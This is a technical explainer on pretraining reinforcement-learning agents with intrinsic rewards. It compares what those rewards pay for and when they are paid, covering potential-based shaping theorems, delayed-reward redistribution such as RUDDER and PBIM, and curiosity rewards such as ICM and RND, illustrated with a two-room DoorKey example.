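# Pretraining reinforcement-learning agents with intrinsic rewards: what to reward, when to pay it, and what carries over to later tasks

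## Background: two training phases and two choices about reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An engineer usually writes the reward for one task, and the agent learns that task from scratch. Pretraining with intrinsic rewards splits training into two phases. In the first, the agent has no task and trains on an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience. This could be a bonus for moving an object or for an observation it failed to predict. In the second, it receives the task reward, which defines the task its designers care about and which many papers call extrinsic reward. Researchers hope that the first phase gives the agent abilities that help it learn the task faster.

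The designer of the first phase has to decide what to reward and whether to give the reward immediately or only at the end of an episode. Both decisions may affect how well the agent does on a later task, even though neither is based on that task.

### An example and its vocabulary

A simple example task has two small rooms on a grid, with a locked door in the wall between them. The agent starts in the left room, which also holds a key and a light switch. The switch turns a lamp on and off and has no effect on the door. The right room contains a goal tile. The agent has five actions: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, and operate, which flips the switch or, if the agent has the key, opens the door. Apart from the switch, this is DoorKey, a common test for reinforcement-learning agents. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*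 (2021) uses a version in which the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal change at random between episodes, so memorising one route does not help.

A state is the situation at one step, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. At every step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or time runs out.

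Agents try to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the value function as the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there. For a competent agent in the two rooms, standing by the door with the key has a higher value than standing there without it. Many current systems use neural networks to learn both the policy and the value function. The part that chooses actions is called the actor, and the part that estimates value is called the critic.

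### Why a reward for success alone is hard to learn from

A dense reward arrives at many steps, soon after the behaviour that earns it, while a sparse reward arrives at few steps, often only on success. An end-of-episode reward is a sparse reward that arrives once, when the episode ends. DoorKey has a sparse task reward because the agent receives it only for reaching the goal tile, not for picking up the key or opening the door.

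An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which rarely gets it that far. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that picking up works only in the few states where the agent faces the key, and opening works only in the single state where the agent is directly in front of the door with the key in hand. Suppose the shortest solution takes 15 actions. An agent that chooses evenly among five actions produces that exact sequence about once in 30 billion attempts (5 to the power of 15). Longer routes also succeed, so the real odds are better, but the agent can still run for a very long time with a return of zero in every episode, which gives it no way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. The standard example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross rooms and collect keys and torches. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation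 in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes such games as almost impossible for agents that explore by adding random noise to their actions.

Suppose the agent succeeds once, by luck, after 200 actions, four of which were flips of the light switch. The learning algorithm must then work out which actions contributed to the success. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Most methods first credit the last actions before the reward, then pass value back to earlier states over many updates. The final step onto the goal tile therefore gains value immediately, while picking up the key, which happened much earlier in the episode, gains value only after many more updates.

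Pignatelli and colleagues use the example of a key and a door to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. An agent must explore to reach its first successes, then assign credit to learn from them, and it can fail at either. They cite several studies in which widely used algorithms had a few successes in their data but still learned little. Credit assignment is still difficult, and *SpikeCredit* (2026) proposes a new mechanism for it, motivated by the fact that many different step-by-step explanations fit the same episode outcome.

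Engineers often respond with reward shaping, which adds rewards to the task to speed up learning. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) built a dense version of DoorKey that gives rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also adds 0.01 for each cell the agent moves closer to the next of these targets and subtracts 0.01 for each cell it moves away, so the agent gets useful feedback from its first steps.

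The drawback is that someone must already know the solution. Aubret and colleagues add that hand-built rewards often contain errors, and that even a simple bonus for getting closer to a goal can be hard to design. In a maze, for example, the designer needs the length of the shortest path, and finding that path is the navigation problem itself. Potential-based shaping, where the bonus is the discounted difference of a fixed score between successive states, removes one class of error. Intrinsic rewards provide early feedback without requiring a known solution, but that feedback may have little to do with the eventual task.

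### The two-phase procedure

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) specified the procedure with fixed budgets in *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Their agents controlled simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm.

1. Start with random weights for the actor, the critic and an encoder, which turns raw observations into compact features.
2. Let the agent act for 2 million steps and update the networks on the intrinsic reward alone.
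3. Save the networks. Laskin and colleagues kept copies at 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps, to see whether longer pretraining helped.
4. For each downstream task, load the saved weights, discard the stored experience, and train on the task reward for 100,000 steps. This is fine-tuning.
5. Measure performance on the task.

Designers can vary what step 4 carries over. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two main kinds of transferable knowledge: representations, which help the agent perceive its surroundings, and skills, which it can combine into longer behaviour. In the two rooms, a useful representation would encode whether the door is open, and a useful skill would be walking up to an object and operating it. The method in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) always keeps the pretrained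 world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action, and optionally keeps the actor.

There are reasons not to carry everything over from pretraining to fine-tuning. A pretrained critic estimates future intrinsic reward, so fine-tuning has to overwrite its estimates. A pretrained actor may keep flipping the light switch, which wastes time on a task where the lamp is irrelevant.

Some experiments with intrinsic rewards don't follow this procedure. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) train agents on the sum of the task reward and a weighted intrinsic bonus for three of the four methods they compare. Such an experiment measures whether the bonus helps an agent find the task reward, but gives only indirect evidence about what the agent retains once the bonus is removed.

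### What a pretrained agent should beat

A score after fine-tuning means little without a baseline. The obvious one is training from scratch, which some papers call tabula rasa: the same learner starts with random weights and gets the same budget of task reward. Even this comparison can favor pretraining. *Mega-Reward* (2019) compares a pretrained agent after 20 million steps, half of them without task reward, with a from-scratch agent after 10 million. Both agents had 10 million steps with the task reward, but the pretrained one spent twice as long in the environment. That is fair if reward-free practice takes negligible time and resources, as it may in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would overstate the benefit of pretraining. Laskin and colleagues report a from-scratch agent with the short budget of 100,000 steps. They also scale every score by what the same learner achieves after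 2 million steps with the task reward, which is a much higher standard.

Comparing against a random policy helps avoid a different mistake, which is crediting pretraining for success on a task that needs no skill. In *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning*, Marino, Szlam and colleagues (2020) gave agents a written claim about a small world, such as which switch opens a door, and asked whether it was true. They also tested an agent that acted at random and one that stopped immediately and answered from its first observation. Both failed, so the task required purposeful action and the first observation did not reveal the answer.

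To show that a particular intrinsic reward helps, an experimenter also needs to compare it with a different one. If agents pretrained with rewards for surprise and agents pretrained with rewards for moving objects learn the later task equally fast, the benefit may come from practice in general. The rest of the system must be the same for both groups. Before URLB, published methods used different learning algorithms, so any difference in their results could have come from the algorithm. For URLB, Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards with the same learning algorithm, using ten random seeds per task.

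### What earns reward and when it arrives

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward as intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without hidden properties of the environment. Aubret and colleagues report a stricter definition from the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan that requires the agent to have no prior knowledge of what its observations mean. A bonus for handling keys can satisfy the looser definition but arguably not the stricter one, since somebody had to tell the agent what counts as a key. Intrinsic rewards also tend to change during training, which *VendiRL* (2025) treats as typical of them. A reward for surprise at the light switch fades as the agent learns what the switch does, while the reward on the goal tile stays at 1.

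Five families cover most of the methods:

- Curiosity rewards favour observations that a learned model predicts badly.
- Change-based rewards favour actions that alter the environment, often with more weight on rare alterations.
- Coverage rewards favour visiting many different states evenly.
- Skill-discovery rewards favour behaviours that an observer could tell apart from one another.
- Empowerment rewards favour states from which the agent has the most control over what happens next.

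All of these describe the content of a reward but leave its timing open. A designer can choose content and timing separately, as four simple rewards for the two rooms show.

| What earns reward | Reward at once | Reward at the end of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an object | 1 point whenever the agent picks up the key, flips the switch or opens the door | One payment equal to the number of such changes |
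| Entering a new cell | 1 point on each first visit to a cell | One payment equal to the number of different cells visited |

If an agent picks up the key at step 20, flips the switch at step 35, opens the door at step 60 and visits 25 cells in all during an episode, both rewards in the top row total 3 before discounting and both in the bottom row total 25. Rewards in the same row differ only in when the agent receives them, while those in the same column share a schedule but reward different things. Marino and colleagues ran a similar two-by-two comparison. They rewarded changes either to any item or only to items that the written claim mentions, and gave the reward either immediately or at the end. The reward limited to mentioned items uses information from the task, so it is not fully intrinsic.

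Published methods also differ in when they give the reward, even within one family. In the formulas that Xie and colleagues collect, the skill-discovery method VIC (2016) bases its reward on the final state of a run, while DIAYN (2019), another skill-discovery method, computes a reward at every step. Xie and colleagues, Laskin and colleagues, and Aubret and colleagues all group methods by what they reward rather than when, which may be one reason why few experiments isolate timing.

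Some delayed rewards are more informative than others. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. A reward for the number of cells visited, given at the end of an episode, is delayed, but it varies between episodes even for an unskilled agent, so the agent can learn from it immediately. The reward for reaching the goal tile is also delayed, but an unskilled agent nearly always receives zero. Delaying an intrinsic reward therefore makes credit assignment harder, but it doesn't necessarily force the agent to search for a first success before it can learn.

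### From artificial curiosity to a common benchmark

Psychologists have studied curiosity as a motive since the 1950s. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber built a version of it into learning machines by rewarding an agent for improving its own predictions. Developmental robotics, which is modeled on infants' spontaneous play, developed the idea further. In 2004, Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez brought intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning as a way to acquire reusable skills. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) describe empowerment as a possible drive that aids survival without looking far ahead, since an organism with more control over its surroundings has more options. In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner returned to rewarding improvement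 in prediction, this time in developmental robots.

Deep neural networks then made it possible to compute such rewards from camera images and game screens. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues extended the counting of visited states to video games, and Karol Gregor and colleagues introduced VIC. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a curiosity reward that ignores whatever the agent's actions cannot influence. By 2021 the field had grown enough for Laskin and colleagues to test eight competing methods using the same procedure. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* reports some progress toward a reward that works everywhere, but finds that each existing objective still fails in characteristic ways.

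## Theory of timing: what changes when the same reward is paid earlier or later

Suppose the light switch in the two-room example gives the agent 10 points for each change. The episode lasts exactly 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that flips the switch at every step gets a return of

10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 182.

Now suppose the agent gets a single reward of 10 points at the end if the switch is not in its starting position. No policy can earn more than 10 points, or about 8.3 after discounting. Constant flipping earns nothing, because 20 flips return the switch to where it started. The agent does best by flipping it once, or any other odd number of times. Immediate rewards therefore change the best policy as well as the speed of learning.

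The two schemes differ in more than timing, since the reward at the end also doesn't count repeated changes. If the agent received 10 points per change, all at the end, constant flipping would still be best, with a return of about 165. Delay alone matters less, but it can still change the best policy through discounting. For example, an agent might choose between 10 points for an action at the first step and 11 points for an action at the last. If both rewards are immediate, the 10 points are worth more (10 against 9.1). If both arrive at the end, the 11 points are worth more (9.1 against 8.3). Without discounting, each policy's return is the same on both schedules, so delay cannot change which policy is best.

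### Early bonuses that cancel out

Some early rewards leave the best policy alone even though they arrive at every step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form they must take. Give every state s a fixed score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. The theorem states that every optimal policy for the task with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

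The proof for a single episode takes one line. Let the episode run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the sum telescopes. The agent has no influence over s₀, and if the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. The bonuses then shift every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that near-optimal policies also stay within the same margin of optimal.

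For the light switch, let the potential be 10 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Turning it on gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points. Turning it off at the next step gives −10 points, which discounting reduces to −9.9, so the round trip earns zero. A reward of 10 for every change cannot take this form, because it is positive in both directions.

Klassen illustrates the same problem with a row of states in which each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so without discounting the agent can do better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. A simulated bicycle behaved similarly in 1998. If the 3 points instead come from a potential that rises by 3 per state toward the goal, the step back loses an extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points in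 total, as it did without the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which is that any other change to the task reward, except rescaling it, may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar theorem to Porteus in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

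### Why the last potential must be zero

Most training uses episodes that end, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not disappear. Its value depends on where the agent finishes, and therefore on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this term can reverse the agent's preferences.

In one example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with an exit at each end. The agent starts in cell 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Leaving by cell 0 earns 10 points and leaving by cell 4 earns 8. The designer wrongly believes that the exit at cell 4 is better, and so uses the cell number as the potential. All amounts in the table are discounted to the start of the episode.

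| Route | Task reward | Bonus if Φ(4) = 4 | Total | Bonus if Φ(4) = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 → 0 | 9.00 | −2.00 | 7.00 | −2.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 7.29 | −2.00 | 5.29 | −2.00 | 5.29 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 7.20 | +1.24 | 8.44 | −2.00 | 5.20 |

With a potential of 4 at the right-hand exit, the agent prefers that exit even though it is worth less. If both exits have a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −2 on every route, including the one with a detour, so the left-hand exit is better by 1.8 points, as in the original task.

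Grześ therefore requires a potential of zero in whatever state an episode ends, including the state the agent is in when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. He had earlier suggested leaving out the bonus on the final step, but that does not work because the sum then stops one state sooner and the potential of the second-to-last state causes the same problem.

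On the route to the right, the zero at the exit means that the agent first gains 0.7 points and then loses 3. The agent can receive the early bonus long before the task reward, and the best policy stays the same because later steps deduct that bonus.

### What delay costs the learner

A bonus that cancels out can still help, because the agent learns from the early part before it reaches the end. Klassen describes the ideal case, in which the potential of each state equals its value under the best policy. All the optimal values in the shaped task are then zero, so the agent can choose well by looking only at the next reward. A designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent, though. Some agents store a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the return they expect if they take that action and then follow their policy. Wiewiora proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and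 Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that such an agent makes the same updates whether it receives bonuses based on a potential or instead starts with Q-values based on that potential.

At the other extreme, an agent receives no feedback until the episode ends. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that gets one bit per episode, success or failure. They assume a finite number of states S and actions A, episodes of H steps, and a known list of d features that describe each episode. The chance of success is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) of a weighted sum of those features. The learner isn't given the weights, only a limit B on their overall size.

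After each episode, their algorithm estimates the weights from past scores and the effects of actions from past transitions. It then adds a bonus for everything it is still uncertain about and picks the policy that looks best under these optimistic estimates. Chatterji and colleagues measure its regret, which is the total shortfall in expected successes over N episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

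[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^1.5)] × √N + (H + S)HSA,

where κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get and grows roughly exponentially with B. When the agent gets a reward at every step, the best possible bound is of order √(HSAN). Both grow with the square root of N, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero either way. A single delayed score costs extra factors for episode length, the number of states and the flatness of the curve.

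Those factors can be enormous. With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, a separate feature for every combination gives d = 10,000, so d³ is a trillion. Ignoring constants, the bound then guarantees nothing until the learner has had more than 10²⁸ episodes. Real learning may be far quicker, because the bound is only an upper limit. Still, the theorem shows that learning from one score is possible, not that it is practical. The algorithm may also require too much computation. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for environments that the agent can explore thoroughly and features that add up over steps. Its regret grows with N to the power 2/3. After a million episodes, the N-dependent factor in the average shortfall is 1/100, compared with 1/1,000 for the original algorithm.

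The logistic assumption also matters for a task like DoorKey, because it implies that every episode has at least a 1/(1 + e^B) chance of success. For that minimum to be as low as 1 in 10,000, B must be about 9.2, which makes κ about 10,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as success gets rarer, so it suits tasks with a delayed score that varies among unskilled agents better than tasks with a goal tile that they almost never reach.

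A reward for the number of switch flips is an easier case. Chatterji and colleagues cite earlier work by Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor, who assume that the end score is a noisy sum of hidden rewards for individual steps. The learner can then estimate what each action in each state contributes, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from many receipts that list the items but show only the total.

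### Moving a delayed reward back to the steps that earned it

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the delay rather than learn despite it. They first proved that delay hurts both standard ways of estimating value. Temporal-difference methods, which pass value back from each state to the one before it, can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo methods, which average the returns of whole episodes, avoid that problem but pick up noise from everything else that happens before the reward arrives.

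Their solution rests on the fact that two tasks have the same optimal policies if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. An algorithm may therefore spread the final reward over the episode in any way that preserves the total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume γ = 1, since otherwise moving a reward would change its value, and episodes that end. They show that the ideal share for a step is the difference between two successive Q-values in the original task:

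new reward at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The agent then gets each reward when its expected total reward changes. The expected sum of all later rewards is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward.

In practice the Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return from the episode so far, and uses the change in its prediction as the reward. Suppose the network predicts that an agent in the two rooms has a 1% chance of success at the start, 20% once it holds the key, 70% once the door is open and 100% on the goal tile. The agent then receives 0.19 for the key, 0.5 for the door and 0.3 for the goal. Flipping the light switch does not change the prediction, so it earns no reward.

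This looks like potential-based shaping with the Q-value as the potential, but RUDDER removes the original reward from the end, whereas shaping keeps it there and adds to it. In an experiment to test whether this difference matters, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affected its return. Going up and then right lost the agent 50 points immediately and earned it 150 at the end, while anything else earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the better choice faster than three kinds of potential-based shaping, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay.

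On 52 Atari games, the advantage was smaller. RUDDER learned faster than the same algorithm without redistribution on 32 games and more slowly on 20, and it finished with the higher score on 29. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long episodes and may introduce spurious rewards. RUDDER also needs some episodes to have higher returns than others, so it has nothing to redistribute when every return is zero.

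Later methods simplified the procedure. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three of them. One gives every step an equal share of the final return. Another fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. The third fits the return using a random subset of the steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

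### Savings from a good hint

RUDDER computes its early rewards from completed episodes. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) instead studies how much a learner saves when given good guidance at the start. The guidance is an estimate Ṽ of each state's value under the best policy. The true value V* must lie between Ṽ and βṼ, so β = 1 means the estimate is perfect and a larger β allows more error.

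Their algorithm modifies a standard method that gives the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions. It makes the bonus proportional to Ṽ, so the agent explores unfamiliar but unpromising places less. It also caps its own value estimates at βṼ, which prevents high estimates where the hint rules out large rewards. The algorithm can soon ignore any state reachable only through an action that is clearly inferior according to the hint.

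The main term of the regret bound after T episodes is of order

H × β × max Ṽ × √(number of remaining states × A × T).

The comparable bound without a hint has H² in place of H × β × max Ṽ, and depends on the total number of states. In a task that lasts 20 steps and gives 1 point on success, no state is worth more than 1, so with β = 1.5 the factor falls from 400 to at most 30. If the hint also rules out half the states, the number of episodes needed for a given average shortfall falls by another half. A second term in the bound grows only with the logarithm of T, but becomes large if the inferior actions are only slightly worse than the best ones.

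Gupta and colleagues ran simulations in small mazes with hints of varying quality. The hint helped most in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was on one side, because the agent could rule out the other side. It helped much less in a corridor with only one way to go. The maze results and the theorem both depend on information about where the task reward is. The algorithm is given the reward function in advance, and the simulated hints were distorted copies of the true values. So under this theorem, a bonus does not help just because it is paid at every step, and there is no obvious way to get Ṽ from an intrinsic reward.

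### Curiosity rewards that the agent pays back

Curiosity does not fit the 1999 theorem directly, because its bonuses depend on everything the agent has seen, not just on two successive states. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that intrinsic rewards may therefore change the optimal policy. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way around this by making the loan explicit. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its usual bonuses F₀, F₁, … at every step except the last of the n steps. There it subtracts them all, with interest:

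last payment = −(F₀/γⁿ⁻¹ + F₁/γⁿ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ).

An agent that flips the light switch at each of the first 19 steps gains 190 points and then loses about 210 at step 20, which makes its discounted total exactly zero.

The proof considers an agent partway through an episode. A matching deduction cancels each bonus the agent earns from that point on, leaving only the deductions for bonuses it has already earned. No current action can change those, so the bonuses cannot affect which action is best. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most curiosity and counting rewards meet this condition, but empowerment does not. If an intrinsic reward arrives only at the last step, PBIM cancels it completely, because the deduction falls on the same step.

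The method works only until the agent learns that the final penalty cancels the bonuses. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the long delay before the penalty is useful because it slows that learning. However, the large penalty can also teach the agent that late states, which usually include the goal, are bad. They therefore added a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus at each step so that the expected final adjustment is zero.

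Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM with and without normalisation on DoorKey, together with a task reward and a bonus for rarely visited positions. With the largest bonus, agents using normalised PBIM converged after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for agents using the plain bonus. The PBIM agents also ended with shorter episodes, averaging 51 steps against 62. Agents with no bonus never learned the task, nor did agents using PBIM without normalisation. With a much smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, the plain bonus converged slightly sooner than normalised PBIM, after 1.46 million steps against 1.67 million. They suggest that an agent in an easier setting may learn to ignore the bonus before it has solved the task.

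PBIM fails in long episodes because the deduction at the end becomes too large. With a discount factor of 0.99, one point of bonus at the first step of a 1,000-step episode leads to a deduction of about 23,000 points at the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge with Random Network Distillation, a curiosity reward based on how badly a trained network imitates a fixed random one. The PBIM agents never obtained any task reward. The same group's *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) had already generalised the method so that it can deduct each bonus after a chosen number of steps instead of at the end. A delay of one step worked best in the game, but these agents still scored lower than agents given the unmodified curiosity reward.

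The 2025 experiments also included Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, a method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero. The bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. Agents in a two-phase procedure also lose their intrinsic reward, though the agents in these experiments had the task reward from the start.

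The group's new method, ADOPS, drops the repayment. It estimates task value and intrinsic value separately, and adjusts a bonus only if it would make an action look better or worse than it is for the task. Suppose a state is worth 6 in task reward and 4 in intrinsic reward, 10 in total. An action worth 5 for the task brings a bonus of 3 and leads to further intrinsic reward worth 3, for a total of 11. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2, which brings the action's total to just below 10. The agent can therefore still benefit from curiosity wherever it doesn't conflict with the task. A version that phased in these corrections during training beat ordinary curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on a stable policy, and neither is certain with neural networks.

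### How far the theorems reach into pretraining

The invariance results all concern the best policy for a task whose reward the agent receives throughout training. Pretraining has no task reward, so the potential-based theorem becomes a reason not to use potential-based bonuses there. If the bonuses are the only reward and the final potential is zero, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so standing still is as good as opening the door. PBIM has the same problem because its bonuses always cancel. The agent might pick up something useful before it learns that all behaviours are equally good. But any pretraining reward that favours some behaviour in the long run could also change the best policy for a task if added to the task's reward.

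Pretraining also usually stops long before the agent has found the best policy, so fine-tuning starts from whatever the networks contain at that point. Two rewards with identical optimal policies can leave very different networks behind. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained on small grid tasks with three intrinsic rewards, with and without the generalised form of PBIM. It measured how much their movement differed from that of agents with no bonus, on a scale from 0 (same pattern of positions) to 2. In an empty room, agents with a counting bonus scored 0.42. Adding PBIM's guarantee raised this to 0.79, although one might have expected it to bring the agents closer to those without a bonus. Part of that distance could be ordinary variation between runs, or a difference between equally good routes, but the guarantee did not make the agents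 behave alike within the training they had.

Wiewiora's result is more encouraging. It shows that a shaping bonus is equivalent to a set of starting values, so a pretrained critic, which also supplies starting values, may act somewhat like a shaping bonus on the later task. A poor critic would then slow learning without changing what the agent eventually learns. But the proof applies to learners that keep a separate value for each state and action, and it does not cover a pretrained actor or a shared encoder. An agent with only 100,000 fine-tuning steps, as in URLB, may also run out of time before it unlearns a bad start.

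The results on speed have a similar limit, because they measure how quickly an agent learns the task that the reward describes. It is reasonable to expect from them that an agent given an intrinsic reward immediately will get good at earning it sooner than one that waits until the end of the episode. Whether that helps later depends on what the agent has become good at. In the switch example, immediate reward produces an agent that operates the switch reliably and never stops. A single reward at the end produces an agent that may take longer to learn but can leave the switch alone. If a later task involves opening a door, the first agent has already practiced the right action, while the second has no loop for fine-tuning to break. The theorems do not include the later task as a variable, so they cannot settle which agent would learn it faster.

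## Theory of content: what each intrinsic reward asks the agent to do

The formula for an intrinsic reward determines what the agent practises during pretraining. Most formulas contain a neural network that trains alongside the agent, so the agent may behave differently early in training than at the optimum, when the networks have learned all they can and the policy maximizes the reward.

### Curiosity as prediction error

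The simplest curiosity reward would be the error of a network trained to predict the next camera image. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No network can predict every pixel, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts features instead of pixels. An encoder turns each observation s into a short list of numbers, φ(s). An inverse model takes the features before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took. A forward model takes the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features afterwards, φ̂(s′). The reward is the forward model's error, multiplied by a constant η:

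r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

After each stretch of experience, all the networks train together to minimise

−λ × (expected sum of rewards) + (1 − β) × (inverse model's error) + β × (forward model's error),

where λ and β are weights. The policy seeks out large forward errors while the forward model reduces them. The inverse model only needs to identify actions, so the encoder has no incentive to keep details that actions cannot affect. In the two-room example, the features would include the lamp, because the agent can switch it, but could leave out a shadow drifting across the floor. They would include the lamp even if no later task involved it.

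If the environment has no randomness, a good enough forward model eventually predicts everything, and the reward is zero for every action. All policies then earn the same reward, so ICM doesn't favour any particular final behaviour. Anything useful has to come from what the agent did and learned before that point.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four causes of prediction error: too little similar experience, random outcomes, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only lack of experience indicates that something is new to the agent. Random Network Distillation (RND) therefore uses a prediction problem with fixed answers. A target network f starts with random weights and never changes, while a predictor f̂ learns to copy its output on the observations the agent has seen:

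r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target always gives the same output for a given input, and the predictor can match it, so random outcomes and an inadequate model no longer cause errors. Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

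RND's formula doesn't include the action. It rewards an unfamiliar observation, whereas ICM rewards an unexpected effect. If a timer turned on the lamp, RND would reward the agent just as much as if the agent had flipped the switch. The reward still approaches zero once everything is familiar.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took a different approach to randomness. They train five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

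r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f̄ is the mean prediction. Suppose an action tosses a coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. A single well-trained model predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so a reward for error never fades. Five untrained models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.08. With enough data they all predict 0.5, and the reward is zero.

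The next state does not appear in this formula, so the agent can compute the reward before it acts. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this to adjust the policy directly through the forward models instead of using reinforcement learning, including on a real robot arm. They did this only over short horizons, because planning for later rewards requires the models to predict several steps ahead.

### Coverage as distance to the nearest neighbours

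Curiosity rewards compare the world with a prediction. Active Pre-Training (APT), which Liu and Abbeel (2021) introduced in *Behavior From the Void*, compares each state with other states the agent has visited. An encoder turns the state into a point z with d coordinates, and the reward depends on the distance from z to its k nearest neighbours z₁, …, zₖ in a sample of stored experience:

r = log(1 + (1/k) × Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖ᵈ)

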